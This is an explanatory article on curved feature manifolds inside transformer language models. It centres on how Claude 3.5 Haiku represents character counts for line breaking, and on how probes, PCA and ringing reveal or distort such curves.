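# Curved feature manifolds in transformers and how attention heads use them

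## Hidden states, features and the two meanings of dimension

A feature manifold is the set of points that a neural network's internal vectors trace out as some property of the input runs through all its values. If the property is a single number, such as a date or a length, the set is a curve. Researchers have found such curves inside transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and in a few cases have worked out what the network computes with them. In the best-studied case, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps count of the characters in a line of text. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network from its weights and internal vectors.

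### Hidden states and the residual stream

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with an integer from a fixed list. The transformer looks up a vector for each integer (the token's embedding) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. The vector for one position after a given layer is that position's hidden state.

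Layers add to the hidden state and never overwrite it. If $e_i$ is the embedding at position $i$ and $u_i^{(\ell)}$ is everything that layer $\ell$ adds there, the hidden state after layer $L$ is

$$x_i^{(L)} = e_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u_i^{(\ell)}.$$

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) treats it as a communication channel. One layer writes a vector into some part of the space, and any later layer can read it with a linear map unless a layer in between has cancelled it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, subspaces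 and shapes in the stream and pay little attention to single coordinates.

### An attention head as two maps

An attention block has several heads that run in parallel, each adding its output to the residual stream. A head works in a small space, often with 64 or 128 dimensions, and does two jobs with separate sets of weights.

One job is to fix how strongly position $i$ attends to each position $j$ up to and including itself. The head multiplies $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, multiplies $x_j$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key, and takes their dot product:

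$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a query. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.79 and the other two get just over 0.1 each.

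The other job is to copy something. The head averages the hidden states with those weights and passes the average through two more matrices:

$$o_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j.$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the head's QK map and $W_O W_V$ is its OV map. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. The QK map determines which positions the head draws on, and once the weights $A_{ij}$ are fixed, the output is a linear function of the hidden states. The formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales each hidden state before it enters the head, and the position-dependent rotation that many newer models apply to queries and keys. The score is useful for curves because it depends on two hidden states at once. If $x_i$ carries one number and $x_j$ carries another, the QK map can make the score depend on how the two numbers relate.

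### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. The usual account of how it does so is the linear representation hypothesis, which grew out of an observation about word vectors: the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same vector as the step from "man" to "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper on toy models from Anthropic with the wording that caught on, that networks represent features as directions in the space of their internal vectors. A hidden state is then roughly a sum,

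$$x = b + \sum_k a_k w_k,$$

with $w_k$ the direction for feature $k$ and $a_k$ the strength with which that feature is present. There can be far more features than dimensions, as long as the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few features are active at a time. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

By the survey's count, 5 papers had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025, and its meaning loosened as it spread. In the strong version, all features are directions. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including days of the week laid out on a circle and numbers laid out on a spiral. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because anyone can reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". The survey recommends stating each claim for one feature, at one place in one model, on one set of data,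 which is sensible for claims about curves too.

### Features as curves

Whether a circle counts against the hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who had helped to write the 2022 definition, acknowledged that it combined two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly, meaning that their vectors add when two are present, and a feature's vector gets longer when it is present more strongly. Olah thinks the second claim is more fundamental, and a circle can satisfy it.

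Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had prompted his note, and they supply the formal version. A feature becomes a function $f_k$ that sends an input $t$ to a point in a space of a few dimensions, a matrix $V_k$ places that point in the stream, and the hidden state is

$$x(t) = \sum_k V_k f_k(t).$$

If every $f_k$ yields a single number, this reduces to the old hypothesis. Engels and colleagues require a multi-dimensional feature to be irreducible, so that two ordinary features can't be combined and counted as one two-dimensional feature. No rotation may split it into statistically independent parts, such as the latitude and longitude of a place, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in two open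 models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A footnote in their paper resolves most of the disagreement over terms. The circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

So the two views are compatible. A curve lies in a linear subspace, later layers can read that subspace with linear maps, and other features can sit in other subspaces. Calling a feature linear in this sense is informative only if its subspace is low-dimensional compared with the residual stream, since any curve lies in the full stream.

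Each point on the curve still defines a direction, the ray from the origin through that point, which behaves like an ordinary feature with one fixed meaning, such as "this is character 42 of the line". Rays for neighbouring values are nearly parallel. Olah describes a manifold as something like a continuous, infinite collection of one-dimensional features. He suggests continuity as a reason to prefer the curve to a collection, because if the model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between those days also represent something. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes that the similarity of two vectors on the manifold may encode the length of the shortest path between them along it.

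### Intrinsic and linear dimension

The "dimension" of a curve can mean two things. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its linear dimension is the number of independent straight directions needed to span a space that contains it.

Take the circle $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. One number, $\theta$, says where you are on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. No straight line contains it and a plane does, so its linear dimension is 2. Now add two faster circular motions driven by the same $\theta$:

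$$\gamma(\theta) = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \cos 3\theta,\ \sin 3\theta).$$

A single number still fixes the position, so the intrinsic dimension is still 1. But no fixed weighted sum of the six coordinates stays constant for every $\theta$ unless all the weights are zero, so no flat five-dimensional space contains the curve, and it spans all six dimensions. Adding frequencies can increase the number of dimensions the curve spans, up to the dimension of the residual stream, while the intrinsic dimension stays 1. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is of this kind. It represents one number along a curved path in about six dimensions.

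The intrinsic dimension of a feature manifold conventionally excludes the feature's strength. Changing the strength scales the whole curve about the origin, so the full set of hidden-state contributions is a cone over the curve, which has one more dimension than the curve itself.

The standard tool for counting linear dimensions is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the mean from a set of points, finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. The linear dimension is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen share of the total variance, often 95%.

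The number of dimensions PCA reports depends on the share of variance the researcher chooses to keep. In the six-dimensional example, with $\theta$ spread evenly, every coordinate carries a sixth of the variance and PCA reports 6. If the second circle is shrunk to half its size and the third to a quarter, the variance splits into roughly 76%, 19% and 5% across the three circles. Four directions now reach 95.2%, so a researcher with a 95% threshold reports 4, while one with a 99% threshold still reports 6. The curve still spans all six dimensions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the general point that the exact number of dimensions a set spans stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, while PCA's ranking depends on how length is measured. Intrinsic dimension also stays the same under such changes, but it is harder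 to get from data, and the common estimators infer it from distances between close neighbours.

The curvature of a feature manifold such as $\gamma$ is how fast the curve's direction turns per unit of length. A circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$. Every point of $\gamma$ lies at distance $\sqrt{3}$ from the origin, and its curvature is about 0.71, compared with 0.58 for a circle of that radius. $\gamma$ is also more than twice as long as that circle, which leaves more room between neighbouring values. Some papers use "curvature" for something else. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) measures how sharply a single token's hidden state changes direction from one layer to the next, which describes a path through the layers rather than the shape of a feature.

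### Cosine similarity and probes

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so it is useful for comparing a feature's values when length stands for the feature's strength and angle for its value.

Yao and colleagues show that angles are more meaningful in some parts of a transformer than in others. If you multiply the first coordinate of every query in a head by ten and divide the first coordinate of every key by ten, the attention scores stay the same, and so does the model's output. But the angles among the queries change, as do those between queries and keys. A cosine measured inside a head therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of weights. This rescaling does not change the residual stream.

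A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable from hidden states. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, and its accuracy on new data shows how well the variable can be read at that layer. That accuracy can depend heavily on how the variable is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of Othello games, where linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

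A probe's high accuracy does not establish what shape a feature's representation has or whether the model uses it. A linear regression on Haiku's hidden states after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but Gurnee and colleagues point out that this does not mean the model stores the count along a straight line. On a spiral staircase, height alone identifies each step even though the steps wind around. High accuracy also shows only that the information is present in the hidden state. To show that later layers rely on it, one has to change the hidden state and observe the effect on the output.

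### The line-breaking task

Much of the text that language models train on has a fixed width, including source code, old emails and scanned judgments. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to predict where the lines end. Gurnee and colleagues use a passage about chemical elements wrapped at 50 characters, whose last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves eight. The next word is "aluminum", which with the space before it would bring the line to 51, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to only 46, so the right prediction is the word itself. Both versions of the line have the same number of characters so far, so the right prediction depends on the length of a word that has not appeared yet.

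A person can see that the line is nearly full, but the model receives only a list of integers, which don't show how many characters each token contains. The model's layers have to count the characters since the last line break, subtract that count from the line width, and compare the remainder with the length of the word the model would otherwise produce.

The model also has to infer the line width, because the text never states it. The first line of the passage is 49 characters long, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53. From that alone, the width could be anything from 49 to 52, and "aluminum" would just fit at 51. Gurnee and colleagues do not determine how close the model comes to the best possible inference from such bounds. They focus on how it uses the lengths of the earlier lines. When they re-wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku put high probability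 on line breaks in the right places by the third line.

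## Plotting the curve that a variable traces

To plot the feature manifold of a known variable, you collect hidden states from text in which the variable takes many values, average the hidden states at each value, and apply PCA to the averages. You can check the result with probes trained on the same hidden states. The calculations are easy, and most of the possible mistakes are in the choice of variable and text.

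### Choosing the variable

A good candidate is a quantity that the model needs to predict ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues think that tasks that came up often in training, and that the model does consistently well, are more likely to have crisp mechanisms than tasks that mainly interest human investigators. Line breaking is such a task. In a study they cite, which clustered the skills of a 70-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family, predicting line breaks in fixed-width text was one of the top 400 clusters.

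The variable also has to match something that the model represents, which is hard to know in advance. The Anthropic team first tried to understand line breaking in Haiku with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current token's position and the line width. They also looked at the wrong tokens, because they had not expected Haiku to represent the width only at the line-break tokens. They had started with linear regressions, which fit only a single direction.

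A probe for the number of characters left in the line would give confusing results in the earliest layers, where an ordinary token carries the count of characters so far but not the line width. The probe would have to estimate the characters left from the count alone, and its middling score would be hard to interpret. Yet this variable seems an obvious choice, since the model needs it to decide whether to break the line. The team found the right variables only after a separate network had extracted features from Haiku without labels and they had tested those features on synthetic text.

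The variable they settled on is the number of characters since the last line break, including the characters of the current token.

### Varying it independently

To make their dataset, Gurnee and colleagues took varied prose, removed every line break, and put new ones in at the last word boundary that fits within $k$ characters. They used 28 widths, $k = 15, 20, \ldots, 150$. For example, at $k = 40$, the first line of the Gettysburg Address is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters, because adding "fathers" would take it to 42. The next two lines have 40 and 39 characters.

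An assumption stated by Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, explains why so many widths are useful. Write a hidden state as $x = \phi(c) + \eta$, where $\phi(c)$ is the curve's point for count $c$ and $\eta$ is the contribution of everything else about the text. The average over all tokens with count $c$ is then

$$\mu_c = \phi(c) + \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid c].$$

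If everything else is independent of the count, the last term is the same vector for every $c$, so the averages trace the feature manifold, shifted by a constant. If something else varies with the count, the last term varies too, and the plot shows the sum of two curves.

Wrapping every text at one width creates this problem. For *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which repeats part of the Haiku analysis on open models, T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. At count $c$, the line limit is always $150 - c$ characters away, so the averages are the same whether the plot labels them by count or by distance to the limit. In the three strongest models for which T-Tech fitted a period, the path of the averages makes one full turn in about 155 characters, which T-Tech notes matches the length of the lines. With a single width, nobody can tell whether the turn depends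 on the characters used, the characters left or the fraction of the line that is full. Wrapping the same documents at 75 characters as well would help to separate these possibilities.

The Haiku data break the link for most counts, but not all. A count of 20 can occur at 27 of the 28 widths, with the limit 0 to 130 characters away, but a count of 140 can occur at only three widths, with the limit at most 10 characters away. The far end of the curve therefore reflects nearness to the limit as well as the count. At the near end, the average also depends on which tokens are included. Because the count includes the current token, the only tokens with a count of 1 are single characters at the start of a line, and their average reflects their identity as well as their position. I would trust the middle of the curve most.

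### The centroid curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's hidden states after layer 2 at each character count from 1 to 150. The centroid curve is the path through these 150 averages. The top six principal components capture 95% of the variance, although 150 points could span up to 149 dimensions after their mean is subtracted. The team calls the space spanned by these six components the character-count subspace. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three. A three-dimensional plot leaves out three of the six components, so two counts that look close in it may be far apart in the others.

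PCA has to run on the averages because the directions of greatest variance across single tokens reflect whatever varies most in the text, which would obscure the count. Averaging removes most of that other variation.

The shape of the path also depends on the layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) includes plots of such averages at six layers of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. In early layers the path resembles a line squashed at one end. It becomes a smooth spiral at layers 18 and 22, and has extra grooves by layer 26. Plotting only layer 2, the layer used for Haiku, would have missed the spiral. A probe can help to choose the layer. T-Tech's linear probe for the count did best at layer 18 in the same model.

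When a variable has only a few values, a pattern among the averages can arise by chance. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a check for this in a model trained on text with a hidden variable that moves around a ring of eight states. The eight averages appeared in ring order in a two-dimensional PCA plot. The researchers then fitted the same pattern to all 2,520 ways of arranging eight states on a ring, and the true order explained more variance than any other. In two control models, the true order ranked in the middle. They also averaged only over the part of each document before the variable first changed, so that earlier states could not affect the averages.

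### Probes on single tokens

Gurnee and colleagues also trained a logistic probe that classifies each hidden state as one of 150 counts. The probe has a weight vector for each count, and a softmax turns the vectors' dot products with the hidden state into probabilities.

The training labels do not encode that 41 is next to 42, so any order among the weight vectors must come from the hidden states. Six principal components capture 82% of the variance of the 150 weight vectors, compared with 95% for the averages. Six is still a small number of dimensions for 150 classes. The percentages can differ because a classifier's weights also depend on the noise, and training gives more weight to directions in which other features vary little.

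After layer 1, the logistic probe's root mean square error is about 5 characters. The linear regression is probably about as accurate. If each width contributes the same amount of text, the counts have a standard deviation of about 33 characters, so the regression's $R^2$ of 0.985 implies a typical error of about 4 characters. An error of that size matters for this task because "aluminum" exceeds the 50-character limit by only one character.

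### Why a good linear fit leaves the shape open

Place points evenly along a half-circle, at $(\sin\theta, \cos\theta)$ for $\theta$ from −90° to 90°, and use linear regression to predict $\theta$ from the two coordinates. The second coordinate is no help, since it is the same at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The first coordinate alone gives

$$R^2 = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.9855,$$

which is almost exactly the score for Haiku. On a gentler arc, a quarter of a circle, the same regression reaches 0.999. Yet by the end of the half-circle the path is heading in the opposite direction from the one in which it began, and 16% of the variance is in the coordinate that the regression ignores. As on the spiral staircase, one direction of steady advance is enough, and the residual stream has a great many to choose from.

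One remedy is to reverse the regression and predict the hidden state from the variable. On the half-circle, a straight-line function of $\theta$ accounts for about 83% of the variance of the points, and the bend accounts for the other 17%. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, propose this reverse $R^2$ as one of three checks on linear probes. They passed pairs of numbers through a fixed random non-linear map and then through a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly whether or not they had trained the network. But at 1,024 units, the reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 0.2 for an untrained one.

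They applied the check to vision models, not language models, where it would need some care. A low reverse $R^2$ can mean that the variable follows a curve, or that unrelated features account for most of the variance. In a language model's individual hidden states, the unrelated features would dominate. The averages contain much less of that unrelated variation, so a low reverse $R^2$ on them is better evidence of a curve.

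Like a linear probe, Modell's method, the Manifold Probe, predicts from the hidden state, but it does not fix the target in advance. It searches for a smooth function of the variable that a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates can predict, then for another uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A second regression finds the direction in the hidden states that corresponds to each function. A straight line yields only one such function, the variable itself up to shift and scale. The half-circle yields two, $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$, and a linear probe can predict both perfectly even though it can't predict $\theta$ perfectly.

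Modell ran the probe on hidden states from Llama 2 7B for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The hidden states linearly predict the release year and several other functions of it, which together place the years on a bent curve. After a rotation, the first five functions roughly separate the decades. The method suits data like these because the release dates are decimal years, so few works share an exact value and plain averages would require choosing bins.

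### Single tokens around the averages

The centroid curve can be clean even when individual tokens scatter widely around it. Averaging $n$ independent tokens shrinks their scatter by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. T-Tech's documents contain at least 10,000 lines, so each count has at least 2,000 tokens if tokens are four or five characters long. The averages then scatter up to 45 times less than the tokens do. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) plotted averages for variables such as indentation and bracket depth. They warn that a low-dimensional centroid curve does not guarantee that individual tokens lie near any curve.

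T-Tech's results for Gemma 3 4B show how far the two can diverge. Three principal components hold 98.2% of the variance of the averages, a larger share than in any other model T-Tech tested, but the best linear probe for the count reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.491, the second-lowest score. Averaging can hide a lot of variation. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) grouped hidden states from near the end of several language models by the token that came next, and in all but one model, differences within the groups made up 79 to 91% of the total variance. The grouping was by next token rather than by count, but a count that matters mainly in wrapped text is unlikely to account for more of the variance than the next token does.

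The average may also hide structure in the scatter. If tokens with a count of 30 formed one cluster in narrow texts and another in wide texts, their average would fall between the clusters, where there might be no tokens. Haiku's representation of the count shows some sign of depending on width. Gurnee and colleagues found three features that respond to roughly the same range of counts. One is active at all widths, one is more active on wide lines, and one is more active on tokens close to the limit. Plotting a separate centroid curve for each width would show how much the curve depends on width.

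A single outlying value can mislead as well. For bracket depth, the number of brackets open at a given point, Bassi and Tomar report that one component holds more than 90% of the variance of the averages in the middle and later layers, and they count this as a one-dimensional manifold. But at layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and the average for depth 0 lies far from them. One distant point is enough to make one component dominate, however the others are arranged. Their probes for depth were at least 99% accurate on the training data but only 53 to 57% accurate on new data, probably because particular bracket characters tended to appear at particular depths.

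A more direct check is to project single tokens into the subspace and find the point on the curve nearest to each. Gurnee and colleagues describe that point as the model's estimate of the count, and the length of the projection as its confidence. This check gives both the error along the curve, which is the difference between the estimate and the true count, and the token's distance from the curve.

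## Why the curve bends, and when the bending is an artefact

Haiku represents character counts along a one-dimensional curve that winds through six dimensions. The Anthropic team thinks the winding lets the model distinguish neighbouring counts without using many dimensions. But PCA produces wave-like curves from almost any data that change smoothly, so a helix in a PCA plot is weak evidence for this explanation unless other measurements support it.

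### What a straight line would cost

Suppose a model stored the counts from 1 to 150 along a ray from the origin, with equal gaps $\delta$. The model could tell neighbouring counts, such as 41 and 42, apart despite noise only if $\delta$ were large enough. The vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that such a range of lengths causes trouble in a transformer. The normalisation before each head makes this worse, because it removes most differences in length and leaves differences in direction. Seen from the origin, any straight line spans at most 180°, so 150 counts along it would be at most about 1.2° apart on average.

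Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would put neighbouring counts 90° apart, but it would use 150 dimensions for one variable. It would also mean that a model off by one count wrote a vector as far from the correct one as a model off by a hundred.

A bent curve balances keeping neighbouring counts apart against using few dimensions. A circle needs two dimensions and separates neighbouring counts by 2.4°. The six-dimensional curve $\gamma$, which combines three circular motions, separates them by about 5.2°. If this tradeoff is why the curve bends, a variable with fewer values should need fewer dimensions. Haiku's estimate of the characters left in the line fits this prediction, since two principal components capture 92% of the variance for distances under 40 characters.

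*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) tests an "onion" hypothesis, in which a speech sound's vector keeps the same direction everywhere in a sequence and only its length encodes position. The vectors did get shorter at later positions, as the hypothesis predicts, but their direction also changed. A spiral code, which allows both changes, did better than the onion code in both of the paper's settings.

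Bending also increases what the next layer can compute with a linear map. If the counts lie on a straight line, a linear map can only return a value that rises or falls steadily with the count, so it can't return one that is high for counts of 35 to 55 and low on either side. Modell and colleagues illustrate the benefit of bending with a curve whose coordinates include $1, z, z^2, \ldots, z^p$, up to a common scale. A linear map can then compute any polynomial in $z$ of degree $p$. Their construction takes $p+2$ dimensions, because one extra coordinate keeps all the vectors at the same length. Attention heads also need the extra dimensions, because they compare curves by rotating them.

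### Ringing

In Haiku, the vectors for nearby counts are similar. As the counts move apart, the cosine similarity falls below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, a term from signal processing. It follows from packing many values into a few dimensions.

To see why, suppose $n$ values lie on a circle and we want $n$ vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. The desired cosine similarities form an $n \times n$ matrix $X$. Each entry depends only on how far apart the two values are, so $X_{ij} = f(i-j)$, where $f$ has a narrow peak at zero. In $n$ dimensions, the columns of the matrix square root of $X$ have exactly these similarities. With only $d$ dimensions, the best least-squares approximation keeps only the $d$ largest eigenvalues of $X$ and their eigenvectors.

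Each row of $X$ is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves, because shifting a wave changes only its phase. The eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients $\hat f_k$ of the peak. With $\theta = 2\pi(i-j)/n$, and leaving aside a detail about the highest frequency when $n$ is even,

$$f(i-j) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\hat f_0 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \hat f_k \cos k\theta\Big].$$

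For a smooth peak the coefficients shrink as the frequency rises, so keeping five eigenvectors means keeping the constant and the two slowest waves. If the peak is narrow, these coefficients are nearly equal, and the cosine similarity of the five-dimensional vectors is close to

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}.$$

With 150 values on the circle, this is 1 for identical values and falls to 0 at a separation of 30. It reaches a minimum of −0.25 around 44, crosses zero again at 60, and rises to 0.2 for values on opposite sides. In the full sum, the fast waves cancel the slow ones everywhere except near the peak. Removing the fast waves leaves the slow ones visible as rings.

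Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in the average hidden states, in the weight vectors of their probes, and in the directions of Haiku's character-count features. From layer 0 to layer 3, the probes' similarity peaks narrow and the outer rings rise, as they would if the curve bent more.

A character count has two ends, unlike a circle, so the circle is only a model of it. The distance along Haiku's curve from one count to the next also shrinks as the counts grow. The team therefore checked how well plain waves (Fourier components) fit the curve. They explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which is a close fit because principal components explain the most variance possible for their number.

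Ripples also appear in a simulation that involves no eigenvectors. Gurnee and colleagues placed 100 points, ordered in a loop, on a sphere in six-dimensional space. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side, a width chosen to match the error of the probes, and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve whose similarity matrix has two rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve bend more and strengthens the ringing. In three dimensions the curve resembles the seam of a baseball, as do Modell and colleagues' three-dimensional plots of colours, years and dates.

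The simulation shows that crowding is enough to make an ordered set of points ripple. It is weaker evidence about training, because the researchers chose the forces by hand. The simulated points also form curves that a linear map generally can't slide along themselves, though it can do this with Haiku's curve and the Fourier curve.

### What distance along the curve means

Ringing makes straight-line distance a poor measure of how different two values are. In the five-dimensional example, vectors for values 44 apart are separated by a straight-line distance of 1.58, while vectors for values 75 apart are separated by 1.26. Distance along the curve puts the two pairs in the right order, at 2.6 and 4.4. Modell and colleagues give conditions under which distance along the curve always gives the right order.

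They define a feature as a set of values with a distance $d$ between them, such as years with the number of years between them. Their first hypothesis is that the values and their directions in the hidden state are in continuous one-to-one correspondence. Values along an interval then trace a curve without crossings, and values around a circle trace a closed loop. The second hypothesis concerns nearby values only. It holds that their cosine similarity is a smooth function of squared distance that decreases at zero,

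$$\cos\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g\big(d(z,z')^2\big), \qquad g'(0) < 0,$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the unit vector for value $z$.

The theorem follows from measuring small steps. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since $g(0) = 1$, for neighbouring values this is approximately $-2g'(0)\,d^2$. Each small step in the value therefore produces a step in the hidden state that is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long, and adding up the steps gives

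$$\text{length on the manifold} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)} \times \text{length among the values}.$$

The lengths of shortest paths along the manifold therefore match the distances between feature values, up to a constant scale factor. Ringing doesn't affect this result, because the second hypothesis doesn't constrain the similarity of distant values.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, using a feature isolated by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few dictionary directions). They linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured path lengths through the resulting graph. The years were almost perfectly ordered along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but path lengths did not match the number of years between points because recent years were too far apart. When they replaced each year by $\log(2019 - \text{year})$,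 where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation between path lengths and distances on the new scale was 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times the step from 1900 to 1901.

The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because any smooth curve without crossings matches its variable exactly once the values are rescaled by length along the curve. A test can fail only if the scale is fixed in advance, and the scale fixed in advance for the year variable did fail. The logarithm is still informative because it is a simple formula with a natural constant, but it needs testing on other models with other release dates.

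Dates of the year are better evidence, with a correlation of 0.97 when Modell and colleagues used ordinary distance around the calendar for embeddings from an OpenAI model. They call the match for colours on a colour wheel only weakly plausible. In both cases they first had to project the embeddings onto a few principal components, and they doubt that the discarded components were mostly noise. The graph method is also fragile, because one false link between distant parts of a curve can shorten many paths.

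### Curves that come from word statistics

Gurnee and colleagues explain the bends by their usefulness to the network. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace similar shapes to the training text, starting from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Once you adjust for how common each word is, how often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how many months apart they are, so March and April appear together about as often as September and October.

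Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec learn only from these pair counts. Their vectors store the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entries are approximately $\log(P_{ij}/P_iP_j)$, where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ is how often $i$ occurs. In the part of this matrix that covers the months, each row is again a shifted copy of the row above, so the eigenvectors are waves.

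In real text, the association between months or between years falls off roughly as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$ with their separation $\Delta x$. Karkada and colleagues derive the whole curve from this. A wave of frequency $k$ has an amplitude proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}},$$

so the slowest waves are the largest. The months therefore form a circle in the first two components, and ripples become visible with the third. Modell and colleagues had found just such ripples when they added a third component to the flat circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. For historical years, which have a beginning and an end, the theory gives an open curve with non-integer frequencies. Both predicted shapes match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the hidden states of a large language model.

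The theory also explains why linear probes work so well on curved features. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the approximation. For a single variable, the squared error of the best linear probe on the first $r$ components falls roughly as $1/r$.

Karkada and colleagues deleted every month–month entry from the Wikipedia matrix, which covered 25,000 words, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the remaining entries. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. (The plot leaves out "May", which is usually a verb.) "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This is good evidence that the circle reflects seasonal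 patterns across the whole vocabulary.

The proofs cover word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. They don't cover how language models adjust to context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer. The theory also explains less about character counts, because a count is not a word with neighbours in the text. The resolution argument is therefore the more relevant of the two explanations for line breaking.

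### Waves from any smooth path

The similarity between two points on a random walk with a pull towards the centre follows the same exponential as in this theory. This is a reason for caution, because PCA would produce the same waves for such a walk as for the historical years, even though the walk represents nothing.

This happens for the same reason as ringing. PCA uses only the inner products between the centred points. If neighbouring points are alike, and the similarity between any two points depends mainly on how far apart they are in the sequence, the eigenvectors of the inner-product matrix are close to waves. This is true whatever the source of the smoothness. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the same connection for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every site. In these systems, the principal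 components correspond to waves, and their variances come from a Fourier transform.

For a path with two ends, the first component is typically half a wave, which rises or falls steadily from one end to the other, and the second is a full wave. Since $\cos 2x = 2\cos^2 x - 1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Statisticians call this arch the horseshoe or Guttman effect. Adding a third component makes it look like a twisting ribbon.

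*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that PCA can produce smooth curves from a random walk. For a walk of $n$ steps in a space of very many dimensions, the position at step $t$ along principal component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure that two oscillations at right angles draw. The curve is smooth even though each step is nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

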